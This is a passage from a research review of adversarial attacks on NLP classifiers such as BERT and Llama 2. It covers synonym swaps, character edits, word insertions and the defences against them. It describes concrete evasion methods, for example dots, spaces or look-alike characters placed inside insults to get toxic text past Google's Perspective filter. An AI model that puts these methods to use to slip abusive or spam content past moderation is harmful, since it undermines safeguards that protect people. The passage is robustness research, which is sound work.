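Chiang and Lee looked for the cause in the candidate words. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS pools the lists. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and WordNet's synonym for that sense is "commend". But PWWS may replace it with "urge", which belongs to another sense, as in recommending that people stay at home.

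Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT classifier for AG News, containing 26,600 word swaps. In 5,398 swaps, about 20%, the new word was a synonym for the original word in the sense used in the text. In 20,055, about 75%, it was a synonym for a different sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, often ungrammatical in context. Software assigned the senses, so its mistakes affect these counts, and WordNet separates some senses so finely that a synonym for a different sense may still fit. Even so, people rated PWWS's swaps poorly. In Hauser and colleagues' study, the swaps averaged 3.83 out of 7 when workers saw only the pair of words, about the same as TextFooler's, and 2.70 when workers saw the context.

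The other sources of candidates contain even fewer synonyms. Chiang and Lee took words that TextFooler had replaced and collected 30 candidates for each. Counter-fitted embeddings supplied on average 0.22 synonyms for the right sense and 1.01 for a wrong one. BERT supplied 0.08 right-sense synonyms when it predicted a hidden word and 0.14 when the word was visible. More than 27 of the 30 candidates had no WordNet relation to the original word. Nobody rated those candidates, and a word can be a fair substitute without being a WordNet synonym, but the attacks clearly depend on their constraints to reject many candidates.

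Word similarity separates good synonyms from some kinds of bad candidate well and from others poorly. Chiang and Lee measured how well the score separates right-sense synonyms from each other kind of word, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing (the area under the precision-recall curve). Antonyms scored 0.980, because counter-fitting pushes them away from the original word. Wrong-sense synonyms scored 0.627. Other forms of the same word scored 0.433, worse than guessing, because "recommends" lies closer to "recommend" than a true synonym does. A higher similarity threshold therefore favours changes of inflection over true synonyms.

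TFAdjusted's swaps add no grammatical errors that LanguageTool detects, but the tool misses many errors. Chiang and Lee noticed that many of the swaps put a verb in the wrong form, so they tested whether LanguageTool would catch such mistakes. They took 1,039 news texts in which the tool had found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs in each to an incorrect form. LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors per text. Some of TFAdjusted's inflection changes are harmless, though, and a classifier that changes its label in response has made a real error. In one example, BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when "film" became "films".

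Sentence encoders are worse at detecting a change of meaning, because they give similar vectors to any two sentences that share most of their words. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with antonyms, the similarity score fell about as much as it did with synonyms. Even when they replaced up to ten words with random common ones, the score mostly stayed above 0.80, while many attacks set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) had already attacked the constraints themselves, swapping in antonyms while keeping the encoder's similarity score as high as possible.

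BAE had the strictest sentence-similarity threshold of the four attacks in Hauser and colleagues' runs, yet people accepted only 3% of its swaps. In the same ratings, people were more likely to accept swaps with higher word or sentence similarity. But a high score does not guarantee that readers will accept a swap, and an attack searches for texts that meet the similarity threshold.

How a program applies a threshold can matter as much as the threshold's value. TextFooler's sentence check compares each version of a text only with the previous one, which barely limits the attack. In Hauser and colleagues' tests on AG News, the attack succeeded on 84.99% of texts with this check and 88.79% without it. When they kept the same threshold but compared every version with the original text, success fell to 24.95%. On Yelp, the same change reduced success from 90.47% to 49.22%.

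### Keeping the label is easier than keeping the meaning

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people usually agree with the original label of an attacked text. They surveyed 378 adults about texts from nine word-level attacks on DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) trained on IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes reviews. All the texts had at most 50 words. Participants first saw original and attacked texts one at a time, without knowing which was which, and labelled each as positive or negative. Later they saw other attacked texts next to their originals and rated how well each kept the original's meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

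| Attack | Texts with the correct label | Labels collected | Average meaning rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA (genetic) | 87.5% | 88 | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov (greedy) | 86.8% | 205 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 192 | 2.47 |
| FGA (genetic) | 84.2% | 101 | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 226 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 194 | 2.07 |
| PSO (particle swarm) | 63.5% | 222 | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 233 | 1.70 |
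| CLARE (also inserts words) | 55.4% | 195 | 1.70 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.78% | | |

"Correct" here means the label in the dataset. Participants chose a different label for 28.14% of the attacked texts, which Dyrmishi and colleagues present as the share that changes human understanding. But they also did so for 11.22% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for a difference of about 17 percentage points. For TextFooler the difference is under three points, too small to be statistically significant with 192 labels. For BAE and CLARE, participants' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, so they could barely tell which label the texts should have.

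The 85.9% for TextFooler appears to contradict the estimate that only about 4% of its attacks are valid. The two figures answer different questions. A sentiment label keeps one fact about a review, whether the writer liked the film, and discards the rest. If "a superb thriller" becomes "a superb comedy", the label is still positive although the review now describes another film. A text that keeps its full meaning will nearly always keep its label, but a text can keep its label and lose much of its meaning. (Exceptions exist. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* gives the case of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning and changes the correct label.)

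The survey shows the same gap between keeping a text's label and keeping its meaning within a single set of attacks. Texts altered by the Kuleshov attack kept their label about as often as unaltered ones, yet their average meaning rating was 2.09, close to "somehow". PWWS had the same meaning rating, but its texts kept their label 12 points less often. Whether a text keeps its label seems to depend on which part of its meaning the attack damages.

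The outcome of a robustness test can depend on the standard used to judge successful attacks. TextFooler succeeded on 90.47% of Hauser and colleagues' Yelp reviews. If 85.9% of those successes keep their label, the attack exposed a labelling error on about 78% of the reviews. If only 4% keep their meaning by the stricter standard, it exposed an error on under 4% of the reviews. These estimates combine two studies with different classifiers and samples, so they give only the rough size of the gap.

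The label is the better standard for judging a classifier, because the classifier's task is to give the right label. If readers still find a garbled review negative, "positive" is a wrong answer. By that standard, most of TextFooler's successes on short reviews expose real errors, while nearly half of BAE's may not. This result might not hold for other tasks, because all the texts in the survey came from sentiment datasets, and sentiment often stays the same when the wording changes. In one of SNLI's sentence pairs, replacing "sleeping" with "resting" could change the correct answer.

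### Rare words and a cheap defence

Even a real error may be weak evidence of how a classifier handles ordinary text. Hauser and colleagues counted how often the swapped words occurred in BERT's fine-tuning data. On AG News, the median word that TextFooler removed occurred 736 times and the median replacement 18 times. On Yelp, the figures were 4,240 and 19. The replacements were also more likely than the originals to be typical of a different class. Many attacks may therefore succeed because they use words that were rare in the classifier's fine-tuning data.

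If so, training on such words should help. Hauser and colleagues tested this with a two-step defence. During training, they use gradients to find the most important words in each text, replace them with random neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings, and train on the changed texts together with the originals. To classify a text with the finished model, they make eight copies, replace 40% of the words in each at random (leaving out stop words), and add up the model's scores for each label. The random replacements are meant to break up the attacker's chosen combination of words.

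| Model | TextFooler success, AG News | TextFooler success, Yelp | Ordinary accuracy, AG News | Ordinary accuracy, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BERT | 84.99% | 90.47% | 94.57% | 97.31% |
| With changed training texts | 52.37% | 29.79% | 94.82% | 97.10% |
| With changed training texts and random copies | 3.93% | 4.37% | 93.84% | 96.59% |

Changing the training texts removed more than a third of TextFooler's successes on AG News and two thirds on Yelp, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. This result is more convincing than the one in the final row. There, the attack targeted the network without the random copies, and Hauser and colleagues then checked how many of its successes the copies reversed. This does not show how well an attack on the complete system would work.

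Hauser and colleagues take these results as further evidence that BERT is more robust than the attacks suggest. But the results can also be read as evidence that the standard model had a weakness its owner could have removed, since a few hours of extra training fixes so many wrong predictions. Whether the weakness is worth removing depends on who will write the texts the classifier receives.

### Does an attacker need to write naturally?

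*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) notes that attacks can produce rare and unnatural texts, so performance on them may be a poor guide to performance in realistic use. It makes an exception for security tasks, where someone has a motive to look for rare cases. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) base their argument in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* on that exception. Someone who wants to get an abusive message past a filter needs to evade the filter and still get the message across, but may not care about clumsy wording, bad grammar or visible tampering.

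Chen and colleagues consider an attacker's main goals to be fooling the detector, preserving the intended message and using few queries. They consider small changes and fluent text secondary, though they acknowledge that quality can still matter, because people respond more to spam and fake news that look natural. They criticize research for treating fluency as equal in importance to the attacker's actual aims, and for testing mostly on sentiment and similar tasks, which no one has much reason to attack.

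This reply answers the findings about grammar and suspicion, but a change of meaning is still a failure, because preserving the message is one of the attacker's first priorities. Chen and colleagues use PWWS as an example. Given an offensive message about a toaster, PWWS changed "toaster" to "wassailer" and "place" to "topographic", so the sender's point was lost. A spammer or bully would do better to put a space inside the offending word and add some friendly words at the end.

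Chen and colleagues turned such tricks into a simple attack called ROCKET, which needs only the classifier's decision. On a set of tweets labelled for hate speech, it succeeded 72.4% of the time with about 19 queries, compared with 10.4% and 78 queries for TextFooler. BERT-Attack succeeded more often than ROCKET at disguising unverified Amazon reviews (43.0% against 38.7%), but used more than seven times as many queries. On spam emails, all three attacks stayed below 2.5%, so high success rates on film reviews are a poor guide to the risk for a spam filter.

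Some attackers do have to convince human readers. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, point to fake reviews, which have to persuade customers as well as pass a filter, and to phishing emails, whose recipients often know to look for odd language. Existing word swaps would work poorly for these attackers. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants judged 60.33% of attacked texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of the originals. The rate for TextFooler was 61.5%, so a text can keep its label and still look altered to readers.

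Tonni and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no judgement hides large differences in how suspicious altered texts look. In one film review, a character-level attack changed "graced" to "gaced", which looks like an ordinary typing error, while TextFooler changed "american teen comedies" to "usa childish comedies". They collected graded ratings of suspicion for texts from four attacks and trained a model to predict them. An attack can then use the predicted score as a further constraint to produce texts that people are less likely to suspect. These ratings are more recent than the human studies from 2020 to 2023, but they measure suspicion, so they do not revise those studies' figures for labels or meaning.

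Automatic checks are still in use. *Q-FAKER* (2025) introduces an attack that needs no queries to the target and tests it on four of the security tasks that Chen and colleagues assembled. The paper measures the quality of the resulting texts by similarity under the Universal Sentence Encoder, a language model's estimate of fluency, and the increase in grammatical errors.

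## What do character edits test, and what do they leave out?

Character edits usually preserve a text's meaning, because readers can usually tell which word a misspelling stands for. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) checked 50 film reviews that a classifier misclassified after such edits. People found that 48 kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers label news items, and their median accuracy was 87.49% on clean items and 85.71% on attacked ones. A successful character edit therefore usually exposes a real error. What that error reveals about the classifier depends on how the classifier turns letters into its input.

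### From letters to subword units

A word-level model looks up each word in a fixed vocabulary and replaces any word it does not find with a single "unknown" symbol. BERT uses subword units, which are common whole words and shorter pieces from which it can build the rest. Its tokeniser, the program that splits the text, takes the longest unit that matches the start of a word, then repeats this with what remains of the word.

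Suppose a small, invented vocabulary has "superb", "sup", "su" and "per" as pieces that start a word, and "re", "r", "b" and "3" as pieces that continue one. BERT's real vocabulary may split the same strings differently.

| Text | Word-level model receives | Subword model receives |
|---|---|---|
| superb | superb | superb |
| supreb | unknown | sup + re + b |
| suprb | unknown | sup + r + b |
| sup3rb | unknown | sup + 3 + r + b |
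| su perb | unknown, unknown | su, per + b |

The subword model receives the correct spelling as one unit, which appeared often in favourable reviews during training. It receives each edited spelling as three or four fragments that it learned mostly from other words. A typo therefore changes both the visible text and how the tokeniser splits it. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) separates these effects by changing only the split, and uses typos as a comparison.

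Pruthi and colleagues found that character edits hurt BERT more than a word-level LSTM, even though BERT still receives fragments of a misspelled word. One well-chosen edit lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the LSTM's from 79.2% to 58.6%. Most misspellings of "beautiful" become the same input to the word-level model, whereas each one gives BERT a different input, so the attacker has more chances to find one that works. The two models differ in other ways too, but the accuracy of an LSTM that received single characters also fell sharply, from 70.3% to 32.6%.

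### How the attacks choose their edits

HotFlip, the attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues, estimates the effect of changing a character from gradients, as other attacks do for whole words. It represents each character as a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, where the entry for the character present is 1 and the rest are 0. Let J be the classifier's loss, a measure of its error on the correct label. Replacing character a with character b at position j of word i changes the loss by approximately

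∂J/∂xᵢⱼ(b) − ∂J/∂xᵢⱼ(a)

If the derivative of the loss at the last letter of "mood" were 0.9 for "P" and −0.3 for "d" (invented values), replacing "d" with "P" would raise the loss by an estimated 0.9 − (−0.3) = 1.2. Without gradients, an attacker with a 200-character text and a 70-character alphabet would need 200 × 69 = 13,800 queries to test every one-character replacement.

HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a series of replacements, since the later letters in the word all move by one place. It uses beam search to find edits that work well together. It was tested on a character-level network trained on AG News. In one news item, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the network's prediction from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. When it could change up to 10% of the characters, HotFlip made the network misclassify more than 90% of the items, even when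 a success required 90% confidence in the wrong label. The network's internal vectors help explain this result, because after one edit turned "local" into "loral", the nearest word was "moral", and "local" was not among the five nearest.

DeepWordBug, which Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, needs only the model's output scores. It has four ways to rank words:

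- The replace-1 score is the drop in the model's score when "unknown" takes the word's place, as in PWWS.
- The head score is the change when the word joins the words before it, F(x₁…xᵢ) − F(x₁…xᵢ₋₁).
- The tail score does the same with the words after it, F(xᵢ…xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁…xₙ).
- The combined score adds the head score to a weighted tail score.

DeepWordBug then misspells the highest-ranked words by swapping two neighbouring letters, or by replacing, deleting or inserting one. Using the tail score and a limit of 30 edits, it reduced a word-level LSTM's accuracy on the Enron spam data from 96.4% to 25.8%. Misspelling randomly chosen words left accuracy at 67.8%.

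The type of misspelling made little difference because nearly all misspellings became the same "unknown" symbol. Against a word-level model, DeepWordBug therefore mainly tests how much the prediction depends on a few words, much as deleting them would. The limit of 30 edits is also high for short texts, since the median AG News item in these tests had 40 words. Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, warns that too many misspellings can change the meaning irreversibly.

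*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) combines character edits with word swaps. The attack scores each sentence separately, then ranks the words within the most important sentences. For each word it tries five changes: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a character with a look-alike or a neighbouring key, and replacing the whole word with one of its five nearest neighbours in an embedding. It keeps the change that lowers the correct label's probability most, as long as the text stays above a similarity threshold. A TextBugger success rate therefore measures weakness to both misspellings and word swaps.

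### Early tests on deployed systems

In February 2017, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tested character edits on Perspective, a service that scores how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*). They took nine phrases from the service's demonstration page and edited the insults by hand. Changing "stupid" to "st.upid" lowered one phrase's score from 86% to 2%. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" lowered another from 84% to 20%, and putting spaces between the letters of "screw" lowered a third from 79% to 17%. Random changes to the insults worked less reliably, so the attacker had to try several.

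TextBugger extended this to other commercial services. Li, Ji and colleagues report that it succeeded on every IMDB review they tried against Amazon's and Microsoft's sentiment services, and that human readers correctly recognised 94.9% of its adversarial texts. *ReinforceBug* (2021), which presents a competing attack, disputes how meaningful such rates are. In its tests, TextBugger altered over 59% of the words on average and damaged 97.67% of the web addresses in a set of tweets, which would make it of little use to a spammer who needs working links.

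These results show that simple edits worked on real products at the time, but not that they still do. Li, Ji and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which promised fixes, and Perspective later received a new model. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, found that the updated service still had serious weaknesses in several categories of toxic language. That broader finding doesn't establish whether a dot inside an insult still hides it.

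### Typos, spacing and look-alike characters

The edits in these attacks interfere with different stages of processing, so a single repair will not undo them all.

| Edit | Example | Where it takes effect | Repair | What the repair may damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | "stuipd" | vocabulary lookup or subword split | guess the intended word from its letters and context | rare names, slang |
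| Spacing or punctuation | "st.upid", "s t u p i d" | division of the text into words | remove the mark or rejoin the letters | abbreviations, web addresses |
| Look-alike character | "stup1d", or a Cyrillic letter for a Latin one | character codes, before the split into words | map look-alikes to one standard character | numbers, text in other scripts |

A program that corrects one word at a time cannot repair "s t u p i d", because it receives six one-letter words. Swapping in look-alike characters causes a different problem. Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а" look the same to most readers but have different codes in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character. Standard Unicode normalisation merges some variants, such as full-width letters, but not these two, so undoing the swap takes a separate table of look-alikes. TextBugger groups look-alikes with neighbouring-key typos, so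 its overall success rate cannot show which repair a classifier needs.

Even for typing errors alone, test results can depend on how researchers generate the errors. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) uses keyboard layouts to imitate human typos. It compares these with typos made by the same operations but without regard to the keyboard, and finds that models were not equally robust to the two kinds.

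### What spelling correction can undo

Pruthi and colleagues place a word recogniser in front of the classifier. The recogniser uses the surrounding words, along with each word's first letter, last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" give it the same letter information. If it cannot identify a word, it can leave the word unchanged, pass it to a second recogniser trained on more text, or replace it with a neutral word such as "a". The table gives BERT's accuracy on film reviews when the attacker can use any kind of edit in the study.

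| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Existing spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser with second recogniser | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser with neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The version with the neutral word was the best defence, even though it got 10.6% of words wrong in a test of mixed misspellings, compared with 6.9% for the version with a second recogniser. The neutral word gives an attacker fewer different inputs to choose from. Pruthi and colleagues measure this as sensitivity, the number of distinct inputs that reach the classifier divided by the number of edits tried. Sensitivity was 11.3% with the neutral word and 14.7% with the second recogniser. But the neutral word also discards useful information. On a task that asks whether two sentences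 are paraphrases, it replaced some correctly spelled names, and accuracy without an attack fell from 89.0% to 84.0%.

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) discard even more information in *Robust Encodings*. They group words that could turn into the same typo ("at" and "aunt" can both become "aut") and replace each word with the most frequent member of its group. Larger groups make more typos harmless but erase more distinctions between real words, so the method balances the two.

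Because there are so few possible encodings, Jones and colleagues can check the classifier's answer for every permitted misspelling. They allow one edit in each word, as long as its first and last letters stay in place, which gives "the movie was miserable" 431,842,320 versions. Across six classification tasks, BERT with these encodings was correct on every permitted version of 71.3% of the texts. For BERT with the typo corrector from Pruthi and colleagues, the figure was 35.3% when only some versions were checked, and checking all of them could lower it but not raise it. The encodings also reduced average accuracy on unaltered text to 76.1%, from 86.2% for BERT without them.

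### Attacks outside the permitted edits

Both defences performed well against attackers who followed restrictive rules. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens without those rules. Its attack, Charmer, can insert, delete or replace any character, including a space. Charmer first tests every letter and every gap between letters by putting a space there, or removing one, and keeps the 20 positions where this raises the loss most. It then tries every available character at those positions, makes the most damaging change, and repeats this until the label changes or it reaches its limit.

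They retrained both defences and attacked them on SST-2, the two-label version of the SST film reviews, first with five rules in force and then with one rule removed at a time.

| Rule removed | Success against typo corrector | Success against robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Edit only lowercase English letters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| Keep the first character | 98.58% | 88.93% |
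| Keep the last character | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| Leave words of under four characters alone | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| Edit no word twice | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

The result is consistent with the guarantee from Jones and colleagues, which never covered those edits. But it shows how little the guarantee protects against an attacker who can type any character. The dot in "st.upid", an example from 2017, breaks the lowercase rule of the defence that Jones and colleagues published three years later. A guarantee over whole-word edits can cover such changes. CERT-ED, by Huang and colleagues, measures edit distance in words, so "st.upid" counts as one replaced word and "st upid" as a replacement plus an insertion.

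The 100% figures can include edits that change a sentence's meaning, so they are not rates of valid adversarial examples. The rules about first letters and short words also protect meaning. Without them, "not" can become "now" and "good" can become "food". Abad Rocamora and colleagues accept that an edit may change one word's meaning if the sentence as a whole keeps its meaning, but they measure similarity by edit distance and the Universal Sentence Encoder, which can miss this kind of change.

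### Results on newer models

Charmer also works on a larger model. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Llama 2-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter language model, as a sentiment classifier by comparing the probabilities it gave each possible label as the next word. A faster version of Charmer succeeded on 95.47% of the SST-2 texts with an average of 2.55 character edits, compared with 85.79% and an average of 20.91 character edits for TextFooler. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these rates may not hold for current models.

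Research from 2025 and 2026 has moved towards typos in questions and prompts. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier studies found even minor misspellings reduce the performance of both small and large models, though somewhat less for larger ones. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) applies random deletions, keyboard errors and repeated letters, among other changes, to the inputs of models compressed to use less memory. Random typos test how well a model handles ordinary mistakes, which is a weaker test than Charmer's search.

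*perturber* (2026), which introduces a shared library of 68 text changes, points out that robustness figures from these studies are not directly comparable because each study writes its own version of the same edits. Similar scores can also reflect different failures. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) notes that in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, two kinds of edit can change the generated text by similar amounts while disrupting different parts of the model.

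### Errors that correct spelling does not remove

Character edits mostly test whether a model can recognize familiar words when they are misspelled. Results from adversarial training suggest that this ability is separate from robustness to word swaps. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on Charmer's single-character edits, the success rate of such edits fell from 64.02% to 20.34%, but that of TextFooler, a word-swap attack, stayed at about 95%.

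Even character attacks that can insert and delete characters cannot rewrite a sentence within their usual edit limits. Putting "The young cast carried the whole film" into the passive would take roughly 20 character edits, and Charmer allows only 10 on most datasets. Jones and colleagues also say their encodings would be harder to extend to added sentences or rearranged syntax.

Perspective also made this other kind of error in 2017. When Hosseini and colleagues changed "They're stupid" to "They're not stupid" in one of their phrases, its toxicity score fell only from 86% to 74%. Every word in the new phrase is spelled correctly, so a spelling corrector would not change it.

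## What do attacks that insert or delete words find?

Attacks that insert or delete words test whether a classifier depends on features that word swaps leave unchanged. For example, inserting one word turns "They're stupid" into "They're not stupid", which no word swap can do. But an added word also brings its own meaning, so it is harder to tell whether a changed prediction is an error or a correct response to a different text.

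### CLARE's three operations

CLARE hides part of a text and uses a language model to fill the gap. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, gave it three operations:

- Replace hides one word and puts another in its place.
- Insert opens a gap after a word and fills it, so the text grows by one word.
- Merge hides two neighbouring words and fills the gap with one, so the text shrinks by one word. If the new word is one of the hidden pair, the merge has simply deleted the other.

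The language model is a small version of RoBERTa, a retrained BERT. A candidate word z must pass two thresholds:

p(z | text with the gap) > k and sim(x, x with z) > ℓ

CLARE considers a word z only if z is likely in its context and the changed text stays close to the original x, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder. Among the words that pass, CLARE picks the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label. It does this for all three operations at each position and keeps only the most damaging operation for that position. It then applies these edits, starting with the most damaging, until the predicted label changes or it reaches a limit.

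The news item and all the values in this example are invented. A classifier labels "The chipmaker released a new graphics processor on Monday" as technology with a probability of 0.93. The table gives the probability of "technology" after each change is made on its own.

| Position | Best replacement | Best insertion after it | Best merge with the next word | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chipmaker | "company", 0.74 | "giant", 0.83 | not allowed | replacement |
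| new | "cheaper", 0.81 | "budget", 0.78 | "graphics", 0.89 | insertion |
| graphics | "mobile", 0.80 | "design", 0.77 | "processor", 0.69 | merge |

CLARE starts with the merge, then swaps in "company", then inserts "budget". If the third change moves the label to business, the classifier has made an error, because the final text, "The company released a new budget processor on Monday", is still about technology. But this text has nine words, like the original, and two substitutions would also have produced it. A substitution attack may therefore also be able to break a text that CLARE breaks with insertions and merges.

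Li, Zhang and colleagues point out that the three operations together can turn any text into any other. CLARE cannot, because it allows only one operation per position and merges only noun phrases. It can add only one word in each gap, so it cannot append "at last night's screening" to the earlier review of the young cast.

### What the extra operations add

To measure each operation's contribution, Li, Zhang and colleagues ran versions of CLARE on 1,000 AG News texts. The target model was BERT-base.

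| Operations allowed | Attack success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace only | 66.7% | 7.7% |
| Insert only | 68.1% | 7.2% |
| Merge only | 47.2% | 6.2% |
| All three | 79.1% | 6.1% |

Insertion alone did about as well as replacement alone. Merging did worse, partly because it was restricted to noun phrases. The full attack had a success rate 12.4 percentage points higher than replacement alone, and it needed fewer changes.

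How many errors did replacement miss? Let a be the share of texts that only the full attack broke, and r the share that only the replacement version broke. Then

a − r = 79.1% − 66.7% = 12.4%

In at least 12.4% of all the texts, the full attack found an error where replacement alone found none. The share could be as high as 33.3%, because replacement alone failed on that many texts. The exact value depends on how many texts both attacks broke, which cannot be worked out from the published totals. Replacement alone could break some texts that the full attack does not, because the full attack may choose an insertion that does the most damage on its own over a replacement that would have worked better in combination with other edits.

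The overlap matters even more when comparing insertion with replacement. The two versions may have broken nearly the same texts, with insertion breaking a few more. Or insertion may have broken every text that withstood replacement but failed on about 48% of the texts that replacement broke. The success rates are the same in both cases, but a test that used only replacement would miss almost none of the texts that insertion breaks in the first case, and a third of all the texts in the second.

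Part of the gain may also come from having more changes to choose from. The full attack picks from three operations at every position, and the HowNet results showed that a longer list of substitutes can also raise success. A fairer comparison would give the replacement-only version as many candidates as the full attack. The thresholds mattered at least as much as the operations. When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the requirement that a word be likely in context, CLARE's success rose to 95.7%, but the average similarity to the original fell from 0.76 to 0.61.

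The successful changes suggest which words the classifier relied on. About 64% of the replacements were of nouns, and 48% of the insertions were in noun phrases. In an item about the resignation of the US government's "cybersecurity chief", the candidates for insertion between those two words included "technology", "defense" and "intelligence". An insertion like this can dilute the phrase without removing any of its words. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that topic classifiers depend heavily on a few characteristic nouns.

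Adversarial training made CLARE's attacks less successful, but most still succeeded. Li, Zhang and colleagues attacked the AG News training texts with CLARE, added the results to the training data and attacked the new model. Against BERT, CLARE's success rate fell from 79.1% to 61.1%, and successful attacks had to change 11.2% of the words instead of 6.1%. Accuracy on unaltered texts dropped by only 0.2 points. Against a small convolutional network trained on a tenth of the data, the success rate fell only from 99.0% to 95.5%.

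### The variable-length attack of 2021

CLARE needs only the classifier's probabilities, but VL-Attack, introduced in *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), uses gradients. At each step, it chooses at random among replacement, insertion and deletion.

Gradients cannot directly measure the effect of adding or removing a word, because there is no existing word to compare with. Guo and colleagues solved this with a special blank token. While fine-tuning BERT, they inserted the blank at random places and kept the labels the same, so the model learned to treat it as empty space. To insert a word, VL-Attack places a blank in each gap and applies the usual gradient estimate for a swap, with the blank as the old word:

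(e(w) − e(blank)) · ∇L

Here e(w) is the vector of the new word w, and ∇L is the gradient of the error at the blank. To delete a word, the attack similarly compares each existing word with the blank, then removes the word with the highest score.

The comparison attack was a word-level version of HotFlip that works mainly by replacement. Both attacked BERT-base.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | After HotFlip | After VL-Attack | Changed by HotFlip | Changed by VL-Attack |
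|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.4% | 8.2% | 3.5% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Yelp | 96.8% | 9.2% | 4.8% | 12.3% | 3.7% |
| SNLI | 90.0% | 6.3% | 4.8% | 11.0% | 9.5% |
| MNLI | 85.1% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 9.4% | 7.3% |

HotFlip had already pushed accuracy below 10%, so VL-Attack could not lower it much further. VL-Attack's clearer advantage is that it makes fewer edits, especially on Yelp. But Guo and colleagues did not test replacement, insertion and deletion separately. VL-Attack also limits its candidates to words BERT predicts for the context, which may account for some of the difference. CLARE's ablation is better evidence of what insertion contributes.

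Deletion has the least evidence of the three. When Guo and colleagues deleted random words instead of high-scoring ones, accuracy on IMDB fell to 7.9% rather than 3.5%, and the attack changed 5.3% of the text instead of 1.3%. The choice of word clearly matters, but this comparison does not show how many errors deletion alone would find. The method is also a poor model of an outside attacker because it requires access to the gradients and a target fine-tuned with the blank token.

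Three human judges found that 85% of VL-Attack's texts on IMDB and 77% on MNLI kept their label, compared with 73% and 60% for HotFlip. Inserting and deleting words therefore doesn't necessarily change labels more often than replacing words does, at least when the attack makes fewer changes. Still, nearly a quarter of VL-Attack's MNLI texts didn't keep their label.

### When an added word changes the correct answer

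One of CLARE's examples shows how hard the label can be to judge. It comes from MNLI, a dataset of premise-hypothesis pairs in which "neutral" means that the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. In the premise, a woman snaps her fingers and eagerly says a word, "but nothing happened". The hypothesis is that she became frustrated when the spell didn't work. The correct label is neutral, because the premise implies that the spell failed but doesn't say how she felt about it.

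CLARE inserted one word, giving "but nothing unexpected happened", and BERT changed its answer to contradiction. Li, Zhang and colleagues present this as a successful attack.

BERT may not have been wrong. A woman who eagerly says a magic word presumably expects it to work, so if nothing unexpected happened, a natural reading is that the spell worked, which contradicts the hypothesis. On a stricter reading, she may have expected to fail, so the new premise doesn't establish whether the spell worked or how she felt, and "neutral" would still be correct. The stricter reading is probably closer to the task's label definitions, but annotators could reasonably disagree. Either way, the meaning has changed, because the new premise no longer states that the spell had no effect.

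Insertions, like word swaps, can change a label, even when every original word stays in place. Adding "dull" to "a film" makes the statement stronger, while adding "unexpected" to "nothing happened" makes it weaker. Deletions can have the opposite effects, and deleting "not" can reverse a verdict. Sentence encoders are as weak a safeguard against these changes as they are against word swaps.

In another of CLARE's published examples, the text describes a New York clothing company's main store. CLARE inserted "Mall" after the store's name, and the classifier's label changed from company to building. A reader who saw only the edited text might be unsure which label is correct.

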